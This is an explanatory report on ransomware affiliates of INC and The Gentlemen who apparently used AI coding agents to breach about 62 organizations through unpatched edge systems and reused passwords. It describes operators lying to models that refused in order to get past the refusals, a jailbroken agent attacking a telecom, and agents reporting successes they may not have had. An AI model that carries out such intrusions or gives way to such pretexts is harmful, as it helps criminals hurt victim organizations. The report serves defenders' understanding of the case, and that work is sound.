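# How ransomware affiliates used AI agents against an estimated 62 organizations

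## Ransomware affiliates, edge systems and AI agents

On 20 October 2026 the security company SOCRadar reported in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) that affiliates of two ransomware groups had used AI agents to break into organizations. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key, and affiliates are the people who break in and plant it. According to Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026), the evidence came from seven exposed servers that held AI chats, stolen credentials and copies of the ransomware. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) explains that a person wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, while an AI agent carried out the steps. The attackers targeted an estimated 62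 organizations.

### Ransomware-as-a-service

INC and The Gentlemen both run a ransomware-as-a-service business. Each group writes and maintains its ransomware and runs the payment pages and the leak site, a website where it names victims and publishes their data. Affiliates carry out the break-ins and deploy the ransomware, then split any ransom with the group. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *INC Ransom affiliate model enabling targeting of critical networks*, an advisory co-written with agencies in New Zealand and Tonga, defines the business in roughly these terms. It adds that INC itself extorts the victims and handles the payments once an affiliate has deployed the ransomware. Microsoft's *The Gentlemen ransomware* (2026) describes a similar division, in which The Gentlemen manages the platform and affiliates carry out the attacks.

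Affiliates usually keep 70% to 80% of a ransom, but The Gentlemen offer 90%, according to *No Manners Here* (Brady, 2026), a profile from the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one negotiation described in Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026), the group opened at $250,000 and got $190,000. The affiliates would keep $171,000 of that on the advertised terms, compared with $152,000 under an 80/20 split. Check Point's researchers think the better offer is drawing experienced people away from competing groups, according to Krebs on Security's *Who Runs the Ransomware Group 'The Gentlemen?'* (2026). Several affiliates often work on one victim, though, and then they have to divide the 90% among themselves.

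A ransomware group and its affiliates are separate parties, and they do not always get along. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, October 2026) reported that an affiliate of The Gentlemen had run a parallel leak site while extorting two dozen victims, and had cheated the group out of the money. Affiliates can also work with several groups at once, according to the security company NCC Group, cited in Computer Weekly's *Qilin crew continues to dominate ransomware ecosystem* (2026). Silent Push's *No Place to Hide* follows one affiliate through three other groups (LockBit, Black Basta and Qilin) to The Gentlemen. This movement between groups makes it less surprising that one set of servers has links to both The Gentlemen and INC. It also makes the name on a leak site weak evidence of who broke in.

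### Extortion with and without encryption

Affiliates of both groups encrypt an organization's files and also threaten to publish copies they have stolen, a combination security researchers call double extortion. Good backups let the organization restore its files without paying, but they don't prevent the release of stolen data. Attackers using The Gentlemen's ransomware steal data before encrypting files, according to *GOLD SHERWOOD*, a profile of the group by the security company Sophos.

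Encryption still seems to be a greater threat than data theft, at least judging by the security company Black Kite's figures for the year to March 2026, reported in Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026). That may be changing. Attackers who work alone tend to skip encryption because theft is simpler, according to Infobae's *Hackers sin experiencia usan IA para armar bandas de secuestro de datos* (2026), in which the analyst Allan Liska also suggests that attacks with encryption could decline. For this case, it means an affiliate can make money from an intrusion without encrypting any files.

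Most ransomware victims do not pay. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, the lowest rate on record, and that fewer than one in four incidents now ends in payment. In the latest quarterly figures, the average payment was just over $1 million and the median was $400,000. Because most victims don't pay, affiliates have a reason to attack more of them and to want quicker or cheaper ways to break in.

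### The Gentlemen

The Gentlemen appeared in mid-2025 as a closed group and began advertising for affiliates that September. Its main figure had been an affiliate of Qilin, according to Sophos. Brady also cites reports that the people behind the group had worked for Qilin some months earlier under the name ArmCorp. Qilin is one of the largest ransomware groups, and in 2024 it attacked a major supplier to Britain's National Health Service. The founders of The Gentlemen thus seem to have been affiliates themselves, which may help explain why they pay affiliates so well.

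The group grew quickly. Sophos counted fewer than 20 listed victims a month in late 2025 and an average of more than 75 a month in early 2026. In June 2026 the group listed 117, and by 7 July it had claimed 580 victims in 77 countries, according to Brady. Check Point Research gives about 332 victims for the first five months of 2026, while Krebs on Security gives 332 as the total since mid-2025. Check Point's version fits the other numbers better, since it also counted 412 names on the leak site at that time.

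By summer The Gentlemen was competing with Qilin to be the most prolific ransomware group. Palmer (2026), in *The Gentlemen Overtakes Qilin as Most Prolific Ransomware Threat*, reported 300 incidents by The Gentlemen over three months, enough to put it ahead. Qilin led again in the third quarter, with The Gentlemen close behind, and together they accounted for a quarter of all published victims.

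On 4 May 2026 the group's administrator acknowledged on criminal forums that an internal database had leaked, and the next day somebody offered the data for sale at $10,000. It is not settled how the data got out. The information-sharing group Ransom-ISAC traces the leak to a breach at a hosting provider, while Brady mentions an alleged insider. Check Point Research obtained about 44 megabytes of chats and other files from a leak that probably totaled 16 gigabytes, so its picture of the ransomware group is partial.

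The chats show nine accounts discussing victims, tools and payouts. The administrator builds the ransomware, runs the servers and pays people, but also picks targets and assigns them to teams of two or three. The administrator also seems to attack victims directly. Check Point collected ransomware samples from 29 campaigns, and four of them carried the administrator's own contact ID. According to research by the company PRODAFT, summarized by Krebs on Security, the administrator also gives affiliates access to networks, mostly through VPN passwords. The Gentlemen's group and affiliate roles are therefore less distinct than the textbook definition suggests.

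Sophos found signs in the chats that affiliates were using AI models, DeepSeek in particular, but could not tell exactly how. PRODAFT found that the administrator used AI to develop the ransomware and to help with work inside networks after a break-in. AI use at The Gentlemen was thus public knowledge by June. In October, SOCRadar also found records of the agents' conversations with the people directing them.

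### INC

INC, also called INC Ransom, emerged in mid-2023 and had claimed at least 830 victims by June 2026, according to figures from the security company Acronis in The Hacker News (2026). More than 65% were in the United States. Law firms, manufacturers, builders, technology companies and health care providers were among the most frequent targets. By late August, the tracking site RansomLook's *Inc Ransom* page listed 894 posts on INC's leak site.

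Much of INC's growth came from rivals' losses. Police disrupted LockBit in 2024, another large group, BlackCat, shut down, and affiliates of both looked for other groups to join. Acronis found that INC grew by repeating well-known techniques, including attacks on internet-facing devices whose owners had not installed the latest fixes, rather than by using especially advanced methods.

The Australian advisory describes a trend towards health care victims. In June 2025 an attack with INC's ransomware hit Tonga's Ministry of Health, cut off its core services and disrupted the national health care network. A month earlier an organization in New Zealand's health sector had lost a large amount of data, which INC then published.

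Counts from 2026 show how the two groups compare with Qilin. ZeroFox made the first-quarter counts, NCC Group those for April and August, and Comparitech those for November, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The April figures come from Computer Weekly's *The Gentlemen emerging as key ransomware player* (2026), the August figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (2026), and the November figures from the same magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026).

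| Period in 2026 | The Gentlemen | INC | Qilin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 192 | over 120 | 338 | The Hacker News |
| April | 73 | 27 | 107 | Computer Weekly |
| August | 116 | 43 | 164 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| November | 116 | 82 | 78 | Infosecurity Magazine |

In November a newcomer, N0n, claimed 124 attacks, the most of any group. Counts like these rely heavily on the groups' own leak sites, and criminals have reasons to exaggerate. Victims had confirmed only 74 of the 1,122 attacks that groups claimed that month. The counts can also miss victims, because those who pay early may never appear on a leak site.

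### Edge systems

An edge system is a device or server that is exposed to the internet and gives access to an internal network. One example is a VPN gateway, which employees log in to from home so that their laptops can reach the company's systems much as they would in the office. Other examples are firewalls and the remote-support servers that technicians use to control other people's computers from a distance.

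An edge system that lets employees log in remotely has to accept connections from the internet, so anyone can send it a request, including one that exploits a flaw in its software. If the flaw lets an attacker skip the login, the attacker reaches the internal network, as an employee would after logging in. Internal networks often have far weaker barriers between their computers than between the network and the internet.

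In the leaked chats of The Gentlemen, attackers use the edge system as a base to explore the network and try to gain the rights of a domain administrator, the account that manages an organization's Windows computers and users. With those rights, they can copy data from many machines and install ransomware on them. A remote-support server can offer an even shorter route because it is designed to control other computers.

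One flaw can also open many networks, because thousands of organizations may run the same model of firewall and each has to install the maker's fix itself. Those that are slow to do so are easy to find, and the leaked chats included a list of Fortinet firewalls that were open to a known flaw. This is consistent with Check Point's analysis of the third quarter of 2026, which attributes most choices of victim to accessibility and opportunity, with little deliberate selection by industry. Affiliates of INC have also broken in without using a flaw, by logging in to VPN gateways with stolen passwords where the owner did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

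Working through a list of such devices, and then the network behind each one, takes a lot of repetitive typing and reading. An AI agent can do much of this work.

### AI agents, agent software and model routers

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, read the results and choose what to do next. A chatbot only writes replies, and the person using it decides what to do next.

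Suppose a web shop prints the wrong date on some invoices. If the developer describes the problem to a chatbot, it will suggest a few likely causes, which the developer then has to check. An agent can open the shop's code, find the part that prints the date, and run a test. The test fails for customers in a different time zone, so the agent changes a line and reruns the test. If it still fails, the agent reads the new error message and tries something else. At the end, it tells the developer what it changed.

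The model only produces text, so it cannot do this without agent software, the program that connects it to the tools. The software sends the developer's request to the model, which replies with an action, such as running the test. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. The security company Bitdefender calls this cycle an "agentic loop" in ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*. A session is one continuous conversation of this kind, including all the agent's actions.

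Agent software also keeps a record of its work. OpenCode, a free and open-source coding agent, stores session data on the user's own machine, as a similar case in Infosecurity Magazine's *Exposed Server Reveals Rhysida Affiliate’s AI Use in Cyber-Attacks* illustrates. This lets developers resume work the next day, but when a criminal uses the agent, a detailed log of the break-in may remain on a server, readable by anyone who gets into the right folder.

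The model itself usually runs on the computers of the company that offers it. A model router, such as OpenRouter, is a service that passes requests to many companies' models through one account. The developer could use it to have a cheap model search for the bug and a stronger one write the fix, without opening an account with either model's company.

SOCRadar found the same parts in the affiliates' setup. The affiliates ran the intrusions through OpenCode, and OpenRouter supplied the commercial models, according to The Hacker News. An operator, who directs the agent during an intrusion, took the developer's place.

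## What the exposed servers held and how good the evidence is

Agent software records its sessions, so the affiliates left a detailed account of their work. Part of it was in an open directory on one of the seven exposed servers. An open directory is a web folder whose files anyone can list and download without a password. This one held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions, according to The Hacker News.

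This comes to about 62 messages per session, which matches the estimated number of targeted organizations apparently by coincidence. The operators probably typed only a small share of the messages, since an agent produces a new one at nearly every step. Work on one network can run over several sessions, and some sessions may have gone into building tools, so 133 sessions doesn't necessarily mean 133 break-ins.

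### The contents of the servers

Besides the AI chats, Ahmed lists stolen passwords and other login credentials, along with 46 encryptor builds. Each build is a finished copy of the ransomware, ready to run on a particular kind of computer.

The 46 builds may represent fewer than 46 victims, because an affiliate who wants to lock a company's whole network may need several builds. The Gentlemen alone supplies versions for Windows, Linux, BSD, network storage devices and ESXi, software that runs many virtual computers on a single machine, according to Check Point Research's *DFIR Report* (2026). At five builds per victim, 46 would cover only about nine victims. Finding a build on the attackers' own server also does not show that they used it.

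SOCRadar also found knowledge bases that the operators had an AI maintain to track victims, stolen credentials and the progress of the campaign. Agents need such records because a new session normally starts with no memory of earlier ones. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes a similar system on another exposed server, which the security company CloudSEK found. An affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware group kept a project folder for each target, with separate files for the task, the known facts and the progress so far, and the agent had to read them before it continued. Handover notes for each new session listed the access the affiliate already had. The INC and Gentlemen affiliates' files served much the same purpose, though they may have been arranged differently.

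The affiliates ran their attacks through a system named Phantom. *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026), a blog post by an analyst who tracks ransomware, identifies its models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Phantom connected the models to 32 tool servers, which are programs that each give an agent access to a set of tools and are distinct from the seven exposed servers. The tools covered everything from scouting a target to extortion, and one server had tools for setting and negotiating ransoms.

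The affiliates reportedly spent $23,900 on OpenRouter. If all of it went on the 133 logged sessions, each session cost about $180, though the account may have paid for other work too. In an earlier case that SOCRadar investigated, an affiliate of both INC and another group, Lynx, spent $4,500 with a different agent system. The larger bill suggests that the affiliates used Phantom seriously, since few people would spend nearly $24,000 just to try something out. The figure can also be checked, because OpenRouter presumably has its own records of payments and requests, which the attackers cannot edit.

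At least part of the intrusion activity recorded in the files probably dates from 2026, because two of the three software flaws that the operators exploited have public catalogue numbers from that year.

### SOCRadar's view of the actor

According to The Hacker News, SOCRadar believes the actor behind the servers speaks Russian. SOCRadar also thinks the actor breaks into organizations, extorts them over stolen data, and supplies infrastructure to various partners in the ransomware business.

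Ransomware affiliates commonly get network access from suppliers. Kreza (2025), in *SocGholish from loader and C2 activity to RansomHub deployment*, describes specialists who break into a network and then hand the access to an affiliate. According to BushidoToken, the top affiliates rarely break in themselves and routinely buy access from brokers. An actor who breaks into edge systems in bulk could easily end up with more access than one crew can use, and might make money by passing some of it on. The Gentlemen's administrator mixes roles in a similar way.

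It is unclear how many people "the actor" refers to. SOCRadar describes affiliates and operators in the plural, The Hacker News describes a single threat actor, and BushidoToken describes one affiliate of both groups. Security researchers use "threat actor" for crews as well as individuals, so all three could mean the same small crew. But SOCRadar's plural could also cover a supplier and some customers, which would change how to interpret the link to the two ransomware groups.

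IntelFusions' *Ransomware affiliate robbed victims and his own gang too* (2026) reports that CloudSEK identified Azazel, the affiliate who cheated The Gentlemen out of its share of the ransoms, as a Russian speaker from the fluent Russian in his script comments. The Rhysida affiliate also wrote notes in Russian. Such comments and notes are good evidence that someone speaks Russian, but they do little to narrow down who he is, because many ransomware criminals speak Russian and not all of them live in Russia.

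### Attackers' own files as evidence

Files that attackers expose by accident have a big advantage over most of what ransomware groups publish because nobody made them for an audience. Ransomware groups run leak sites to frighten victims into paying. When The Gentlemen listed the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, the page had a countdown but no sample of stolen data, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang*. The group has also faced allegations of exaggerating its victim numbers and recycling old data. An affiliate has much less reason to exaggerate to an AI agent, because the agent would then work from false information. However, when a model refused a request, the operator sometimes lied to it about the purpose of the work.

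The files are also more credible because they include failures, which people trying to impress someone usually leave out. The operators' own logs record mixed results against endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. The published list of software flaws separates those the operators exploited from those for which they had only prepared or studied an attack. The Rhysida affiliate's files likewise show that it scanned hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw without a single confirmed success.

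However, the files may well be incomplete. A server holds only what its users put there and have not deleted, and the affiliates may have talked to the ransomware groups or their victims elsewhere. Similarly, Check Point Research had only a small part of The Gentlemen's leaked chats. The contents of a live server also change from day to day. One of Azazel's data thefts was still running while CloudSEK watched, so a copy made a day later might have differed.

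A more serious problem is that an AI wrote much of the material, and an agent can report successes it did not have. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* covers a case from November 2026 in which the security company Malbear Labs found more than 70 session transcripts, along with the agent's own reports. The agent reported reaching, among other things, what Malbear described as millions of patient records. Malbear does not say in its post whether it checked this with any victim, or whether the agent got into all 13 organizations it attacked through the telecom provider.

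Agent software records each tool's output and the agent's comments on it, and the output is more reliable. If it includes a list of files from a company's server, the agent was very probably on that server, but a comment that the agent got in may be wrong if no output supports it. Stolen documents on the attackers' own disk are better evidence than either, if someone confirms that they are genuine and new.

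By this standard the knowledge bases are fairly weak evidence. They are summaries that an AI compiled from earlier work, and a mistake in one session can carry over to the next. For example, if an agent wrongly notes that a password works, the next session starts with that note, and the agent may add the account to a list of compromised systems without trying the password again. The operators reviewed each step and would have caught some of these mistakes, especially when the next step failed, but they had less reason to correct an old entry about a company they had lost interest in.

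The Hacker News, Ahmed and BushidoToken also all rely on SOCRadar's reading of the files and its choice of what to publish, so their agreement does not confirm its findings. Two security companies apparently read the same open directory from the Aur0ra ransomware group, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026), but they reported different numbers. Gambit Security described AI-assisted attacks on 10 victims in April and May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026). NetNewsLedger's *Exposed Aurora ransomware server reveals AI-assisted attacks, stolen credentials and crypto laundering* (2026) reports that CloudSEK counted more than 20 victims between April and July, four of whom later appeared on the group's leak site. Both counts may be right, but a reader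 who saw only one would get a different idea of the case.

SOCRadar also sells security products, so readers alarmed by the case are potential customers. The menus around its article offer monitoring for leaked credentials, maps of a company's internet-facing systems and tracking of ransomware groups, and a banner invites readers to check whether their AI logins have been stolen. This incentive probably doesn't affect the counts, since SOCRadar would be taking a large risk if it invented thousands of messages that OpenRouter or the police could look for. It may affect the wording, as "AI-driven intrusion ecosystem" is a rather grand name for a crew that used a coding agent and reviewed each of its steps. Most companies that publish this kind of research, including CloudSEK, Check Point and Sophos, have the same incentive.

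BushidoToken is more skeptical about a general trend toward AI in ransomware. It argues that top affiliates have mostly avoided agent systems because the agents are noisy and unpredictable, and commercial models leave logs that could reach the police. It accepts SOCRadar's two cases as real exceptions. It also lists Rhysida among the groups whose affiliates were absent from the trend, but a week later CloudSEK published its findings on the Rhysida affiliate. Researchers mostly learn about such cases when somebody leaves a server open, so they see the careless attackers first, which makes it hard to estimate how many affiliates work this way.

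The best check on an attacker's files would be the victims' logs. CloudSEK says it notified victims and national cyber response teams before it published the Rhysida findings, which gives those organizations a chance to compare the files with what happened on their systems. In the INC and Gentlemen case, confirmation from one victim would be stronger evidence than many articles repeating SOCRadar's findings.

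### The link to INC and The Gentlemen

To tie a server to a ransomware group, researchers look for files that only the group and its affiliates should have. According to Infosecurity Magazine, such files on the Rhysida server included encryptor builds with the group's branding and a copy of its ransom note. Of the files SOCRadar found, the 46 encryptor builds look like the best evidence of this kind. Almost any attacker could hold stolen credentials. Hacking tools are not much better evidence. Sophos found that The Gentlemen's core members share tools and access with their affiliates, so many crews will have the same tools. The AI chats could be strong evidence if the operators named the groups in them.

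Even a genuine build of a group's ransomware shows only that someone had access to it. Azazel was an affiliate of The Gentlemen and had its tools, ransom note template and negotiation channels, but none of the organizations he broke into with them appeared on the group's leak site. Someone who had found only the tools would have attributed the attacks to The Gentlemen, which would have been only partly correct because the group earned nothing from those victims.

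A supplier who served both INC and The Gentlemen could leave much the same files as an affiliate of both. If somebody rented out servers and an AI attack system to two crews, one working with each group, the servers would fill up with both groups' encryptors, credentials from many companies and long agent sessions. This is a real possibility, since SOCRadar describes the actor as a provider of infrastructure.

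The 46 builds may carry contact IDs that could help show who they belong to. A similar ID linked The Gentlemen's administrator to some of the attacks Check Point Research studied. If the builds carry one ID for each group, they probably belong to one crew. If they carry a dozen, whoever ran the servers was probably storing other people's ransomware.

Researchers can also look for traces that stay the same when an affiliate changes groups. Silent Push followed an affiliate from LockBit to The Gentlemen through the license identifiers in copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing program that criminals often use. Silent Push's *What Recent Reporting Gets Right About The Gentlemen RaaS* traces this affiliate over three years and calls the group an affiliate works under "interchangeable". An OpenRouter account or the knowledge bases could also link an affiliate's attacks across groups.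 If one knowledge base tracked some victims whom INC later extorted and others whom The Gentlemen later extorted, that would be a good reason to think a single crew was behind both.

On the public evidence, a single crew with ties to both INC and The Gentlemen seems somewhat more likely than a supplier with unrelated customers. All 133 sessions were in one directory, and competing crews would probably want to hide their victims and passwords from each other. SOCRadar also attributes the intrusions and the supply of infrastructure to the same actor. It is less clear that the operators meant to use either group's ransomware in every intrusion, as they could have sold the access or extorted the victim without it. The finding about AI agents holds either way, because the agents did the same work whichever group was going to get a share of the ransom.

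Stolen data may also move between the two groups. On 3 December 2026, about two weeks after The Gentlemen listed Nvidia, INC claimed to have 650 gigabytes of the company's data. Researchers suspect that INC may have repackaged the same archive, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026). Nvidia says it has found no sign that anyone compromised its systems. The episode may be unrelated to the exposed servers. If the researchers are right, two ransomware groups have claimed the same data, and we can't tell from either claim who took it.

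## How the intrusions went from edge systems to stolen data

The break-ins recorded on the servers followed much the same course, which SOCRadar, quoted by The Hacker News, calls a "recurring lifecycle". An AI agent got in through an edge system, mapped the network behind it and tried to gain administrator rights. It collected passwords, chose the files most useful for extortion, copied them out and moved towards encryption. An operator reviewed each step.

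Some intrusions probably stopped partway. The operators became domain administrators only "where possible", and it is not publicly confirmed that they encrypted anyone's files.

### Entry through an edge system

SOCRadar says the operators exploited FortiClient EMS, SimpleHelp, cPanel and VPN gateways "at scale". These systems do different jobs, so what an attacker gains depends on which one they break into.

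The flaw in SimpleHelp, a remote-support program, lets anyone download files from the server without logging in. These files include secrets and scrambled passwords, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-57727 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. An attacker with access to a support server may be able to reach every computer it manages, including those of other organizations. CISA's *Ransomware Actors Exploit Unpatched SimpleHelp Remote Monitoring and Management* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes an earlier case in which ransomware attackers used SimpleHelp to reach customers of a company that makes billing software for utilities.

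FortiClient EMS is the server a company uses to manage Fortinet's security and VPN software on its employees' computers. Its flaw lets an attacker skip the login. An attacker who controls the server can learn which computers the company has and may be able to change how the software protects them.

The cPanel flaw also lets an attacker skip the login, but cPanel manages websites and hosting accounts. Many cPanel servers belong to hosting companies and have no connection to the office networks of the businesses whose sites they run. An attacker might get a customer database and some email from such a server, but no route to the payroll files. Some intrusions through cPanel may therefore have ended there, unless a password from the web server also worked elsewhere.

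It is less clear how the operators got into VPN gateways, because the three flaws they are known to have exploited are all in other kinds of systems. They may have logged in with stolen passwords, as INC's affiliates have done before.

### The seven flaws

The operators' records refer to seven known software flaws, each with a number in the public CVE catalogue. The Hacker News introduces all seven as exploited in the attacks, but its list gives only three the status "actively exploited". The list doesn't include dates for the makers' fixes, so the two dates in the table come from the security companies BeyondMachines and PacketWatch. A dash means that the accounts of this case give no date.

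| Product | CVE number | Kind of flaw | Reported status | Maker's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleHelp (remote support) | CVE-2024-57727 | Exposes private files without a login | Exploited | 8–13 January 2025 |
| FortiClient EMS (device management) | CVE-2026-35616 | Lets an attacker skip the login | Exploited | – |
| cPanel/WHM (web hosting) | CVE-2026-41940 | Lets an attacker skip the login | Exploited | 28 April 2026 |
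| SonicWall SMA 1000 (remote access) | CVE-2026-15409 | Makes the device send requests for an attacker | Prepared as a target, no confirmed compromise | – |
| WordPress (websites) | CVE-2026-63030 | Lets an attacker run code without a login | Exploit developed | – |
| LiteLLM (access to AI models) | CVE-2026-42208 | Lets an attacker slip commands into database queries | Exploit developed or referenced | – |
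| Drupal (websites) | CVE-2026-9082 | Lets an attacker slip commands into database queries | Exploit developed or referenced | – |

The affiliates exploited fewer than half of these seven flaws. The SonicWall entry describes a plan. The WordPress entry means that the operators had an exploit (a program or method that takes advantage of a flaw), but not that they used it on anyone. For LiteLLM and Drupal, "developed or referenced" may mean only that the flaw came up in the files. Such a mention is weak evidence because an AI wrote many of the notes, and a model asked to assess a website will readily list flaws that might apply to it.

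The status of each flaw also doesn't show how many organizations the operators entered. They could have used each of the three exploited flaws against a single organization or against thirty.

LiteLLM is an unusual target for a ransomware crew. Companies use it to route requests to AI models, similar to OpenRouter's paid service, and a LiteLLM server often holds the keys to paid AI accounts. The affiliates, who had a $23,900 model bill, may have wanted those keys, or they may have targeted LiteLLM simply because it was another server exposed to the internet.

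### How long fixes had existed

SimpleHelp's maker issued fixes within about two weeks of first hearing from the researchers who found the flaws, according to BeyondMachines. About a month after the fixes, on 13 February 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave US federal agencies until 6 March to act. The fixes had been available for 21 months when SOCRadar published its report.

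The flaw also suited attacks on many organizations. MITRE's *CVE-2024-57727*, the official catalogue record, includes a February 2025 CISA assessment that attackers could automate the exploit and that its technical impact was "total". So attackers could work through a long list of SimpleHelp servers well before this case, even without an AI agent.

The old flaw may still have worked partly because some organizations did not know they had the software. CISA warns that other companies' products can include SimpleHelp, so a customer may be running it under another name. Organizations may also lose track of old remote-access tools. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that Acronis found at least one other remote tool on 63.1% of more than 1.8 million computers that ran its remote-management software. Some of these tools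 have a purpose, but others may be left over from a previous IT provider, and forgotten programs are unlikely to be updated.

Installing the fix also does not cancel passwords that an attacker has already copied. On 12 January 2025, while the maker was still releasing fixes, it added password-reset instructions to its advisory (SimpleHelp, 2025). An organization that updated its server but did not reset its passwords could have remained open to an attacker who had already copied them.

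The timing of the cPanel fix reflects less badly on the victims. The fix came out 175 days before SOCRadar's report, but PacketWatch says attackers may have been exploiting the flaw since at least 23 February 2026, 64 days before the fix. It is unclear when the affiliates started using it. A victim attacked in March would have had no fix to install, while one attacked in September would have had more than four months to install it. PacketWatch also cites scans that found over 1.5 million cPanel installations exposed to the internet, though these scans do not show how many were vulnerable.

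The other five flaws have CVE numbers from 2026, so any fixes for them were probably less than ten months old when SOCRadar published.

### Mapping the network and seeking administrator rights

An attacker who has just broken into an edge system usually knows little about the network behind it. Mapping the network shows them its computers and accounts, and which accounts control which machines. They can then find the servers that store documents and backups, and decide whose password would be most useful.

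The operators also set up other ways to get back in, which security researchers call persistence. If the owner later fixes the edge system, the fix keeps out new attackers but not those who already have another way in.

Next, the operators tried to gain domain administrator rights. Without those rights, they would have had to take over systems one by one with whatever passwords they had. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Expands With Rapid Affiliate Growth* describes an earlier attack with The Gentlemen's ransomware in which the attackers reached a domain controller, a server that checks logins for the whole Windows network, before deploying the ransomware on multiple systems.

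An attacker who failed at this stage would find it much harder to encrypt a whole network but might still be able to steal data, because an accountant's ordinary login may be enough to open the finance folder.

### Collecting credentials

The operators gathered credentials with stealers, programs that copy passwords and other login data from a computer. Stealers can often also take browser sessions, which keep a user logged in to a website. Help Net Security explains that an attacker can use a stolen session to open cloud services without being asked again for a second proof of identity. The attacker may then reach data that was never on the company's own network.

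In one case, a single reused password opened an organization's VPN, servers, remote-management system, backups and security management platform. Each gave the attackers something different:

- With the VPN, they could come and go as an employee would.
- The servers were likely to hold much of the data worth stealing.
- Remote-management systems are designed to run software on many computers, so the attackers did not need to break into each one.
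- Backups contain copies of much of what an organization stores, and an attacker who can delete them can take away the victim's best alternative to paying.
- From a security management platform, an attacker may be able to see the alerts that defenders see and turn protection off.

SOCRadar calls credential reuse "the main force multiplier" in the campaign. A reused password works wherever somebody has set it and takes seconds to try, while a software flaw usually opens only one product. Without reused passwords, the operators might have needed five separate ways in. Logging in with a correct password also looks more like normal work than an exploit does, and installing software fixes doesn't stop it.

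With the passwords for remote management and backups, the operators could already control many computers and damage the backups the organization would need to recover, so they might have had little need to become domain administrators.

The public account gives one example and no count, so it is hard to tell how often password reuse made this much difference. The claim is plausible, though, because ransomware attackers relied on reused passwords long before they had AI agents. The Gentlemen's ransomware can use stolen credentials to spread from one computer to the next, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An agent can try a password in more places than a person would, but it exploits the same mistake, which is that the organization reused the password.

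### Choosing files and taking them out

The operators prioritized finance, HR, legal and executive files. SOCRadar does not explain the choice in its quoted remarks, but it makes sense for extortion. Financial records help an attacker judge how much a company can pay. HR files contain employees' personal details, so their theft can oblige the company to notify regulators and the people affected. Legal files may cover disputes and settlements, and executives' files may include unannounced plans.

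Choosing which files to steal also saves time. A large company may store many terabytes, most of it of little interest to outsiders, and a longer transfer gives defenders more chances to notice it. Few victims read everything a ransomware group has taken before deciding whether to pay, so a small set of embarrassing documents may put as much pressure on them as a complete copy.

The operators took the files out through tunnels, connections that relay traffic through a computer inside the victim's network. To the other machines, the attackers' requests seem to come from that computer. Such tunnels are common in ransomware attacks. Check Point Research found that The Gentlemen offers verified partners its own relay system. In the earlier attack, the intruders tried to use SystemBC, malware that does a similar job. A server connected with SystemBC had records of more than 1,570 infected systems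 worldwide.

Broadcom (2026) reports that extortion using only stolen data has "grown immensely" in the last few years. Its example is Cl0p, a ransomware operation that used flaws in widely sold business software, including a file-transfer product, to steal data from many organizations. The INC and Gentlemen affiliates attacked edge systems in a similar way but appear to have gone deeper into each network.

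### Mixed results against EDR

The operators tried to disable victims' security software with a "BYOVD killer" (BYOVD stands for "bring your own vulnerable driver"). In this type of attack, the intruder installs a genuine driver, a program that Windows trusts with deep access to the computer, and exploits a known flaw in it to shut down the security software. The operators also tried to keep that software from noticing their malware as it loaded.

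Their logs record "mixed results against enterprise EDRs", according to SOCRadar. This could mean that the tools worked against some vendors' products but not others, or on only some of a victim's computers.

The origin of the EDR killer is also unclear. The Gentlemen gives verified partners access to tools for disabling EDR, so the affiliates may have got it from the group. If so, the mixed results are evidence about the group's tools as much as about the AI agents.

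An intrusion can continue after an attempt to disable EDR fails, because someone still has to see the alert and act on it. Many edge systems cannot run EDR, and an attacker who logs in with a valid password may not set off an alert. Blocking one tool may only slow attackers down. Infosecurity Magazine reports that when defenses stopped SystemBC in the earlier attack, the intruders switched to other channels and kept their access with remote desktop and remote-access software.

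Still, when the tools do work, they can do damage beyond one computer. Help Net Security reports that if monitoring fails on a management server shared by several networks, defenders can lose the ability to monitor all of those networks during the intrusion. The reused password opened the security management platform itself, so it might have given the operators a simpler way to get the same result.

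### How close the affiliates came to encryption

The affiliates had planned to use the 46 encryptor builds to encrypt six victims' files on 1 October, Infobae reports, citing a summary by the company Paubox. The findings do not confirm that any of the six attacks took place.

If the attacks had gone ahead, the ransomware would probably have locked files and made recovery difficult. The Gentlemen's version stops databases, backup programs and virtual machines, and deletes copies that Windows keeps for restoring files. An INC encryptor can delete snapshots, which are saved states of a machine that its owner could otherwise restore.

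Six victims would be about a tenth of the estimated 62 targeted organizations. The lack of reported builds for the rest is hard to interpret. The operators may have failed to get in, settled for stolen data, passed the access to a partner, or planned to obtain builds later. They may also have deleted old builds after using them, so the lack of builds doesn't rule out earlier encryption.

SOCRadar published 19 days after the planned date. That is early to expect all six names on a leak site, because ransomware groups often withhold names while they negotiate. Even a listing would not show that files were encrypted, since the groups also list organizations from which they have only stolen data. Confirmation would have to come from the victims or from investigators who have examined their computers.

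## What the estimate of 62 organizations counts

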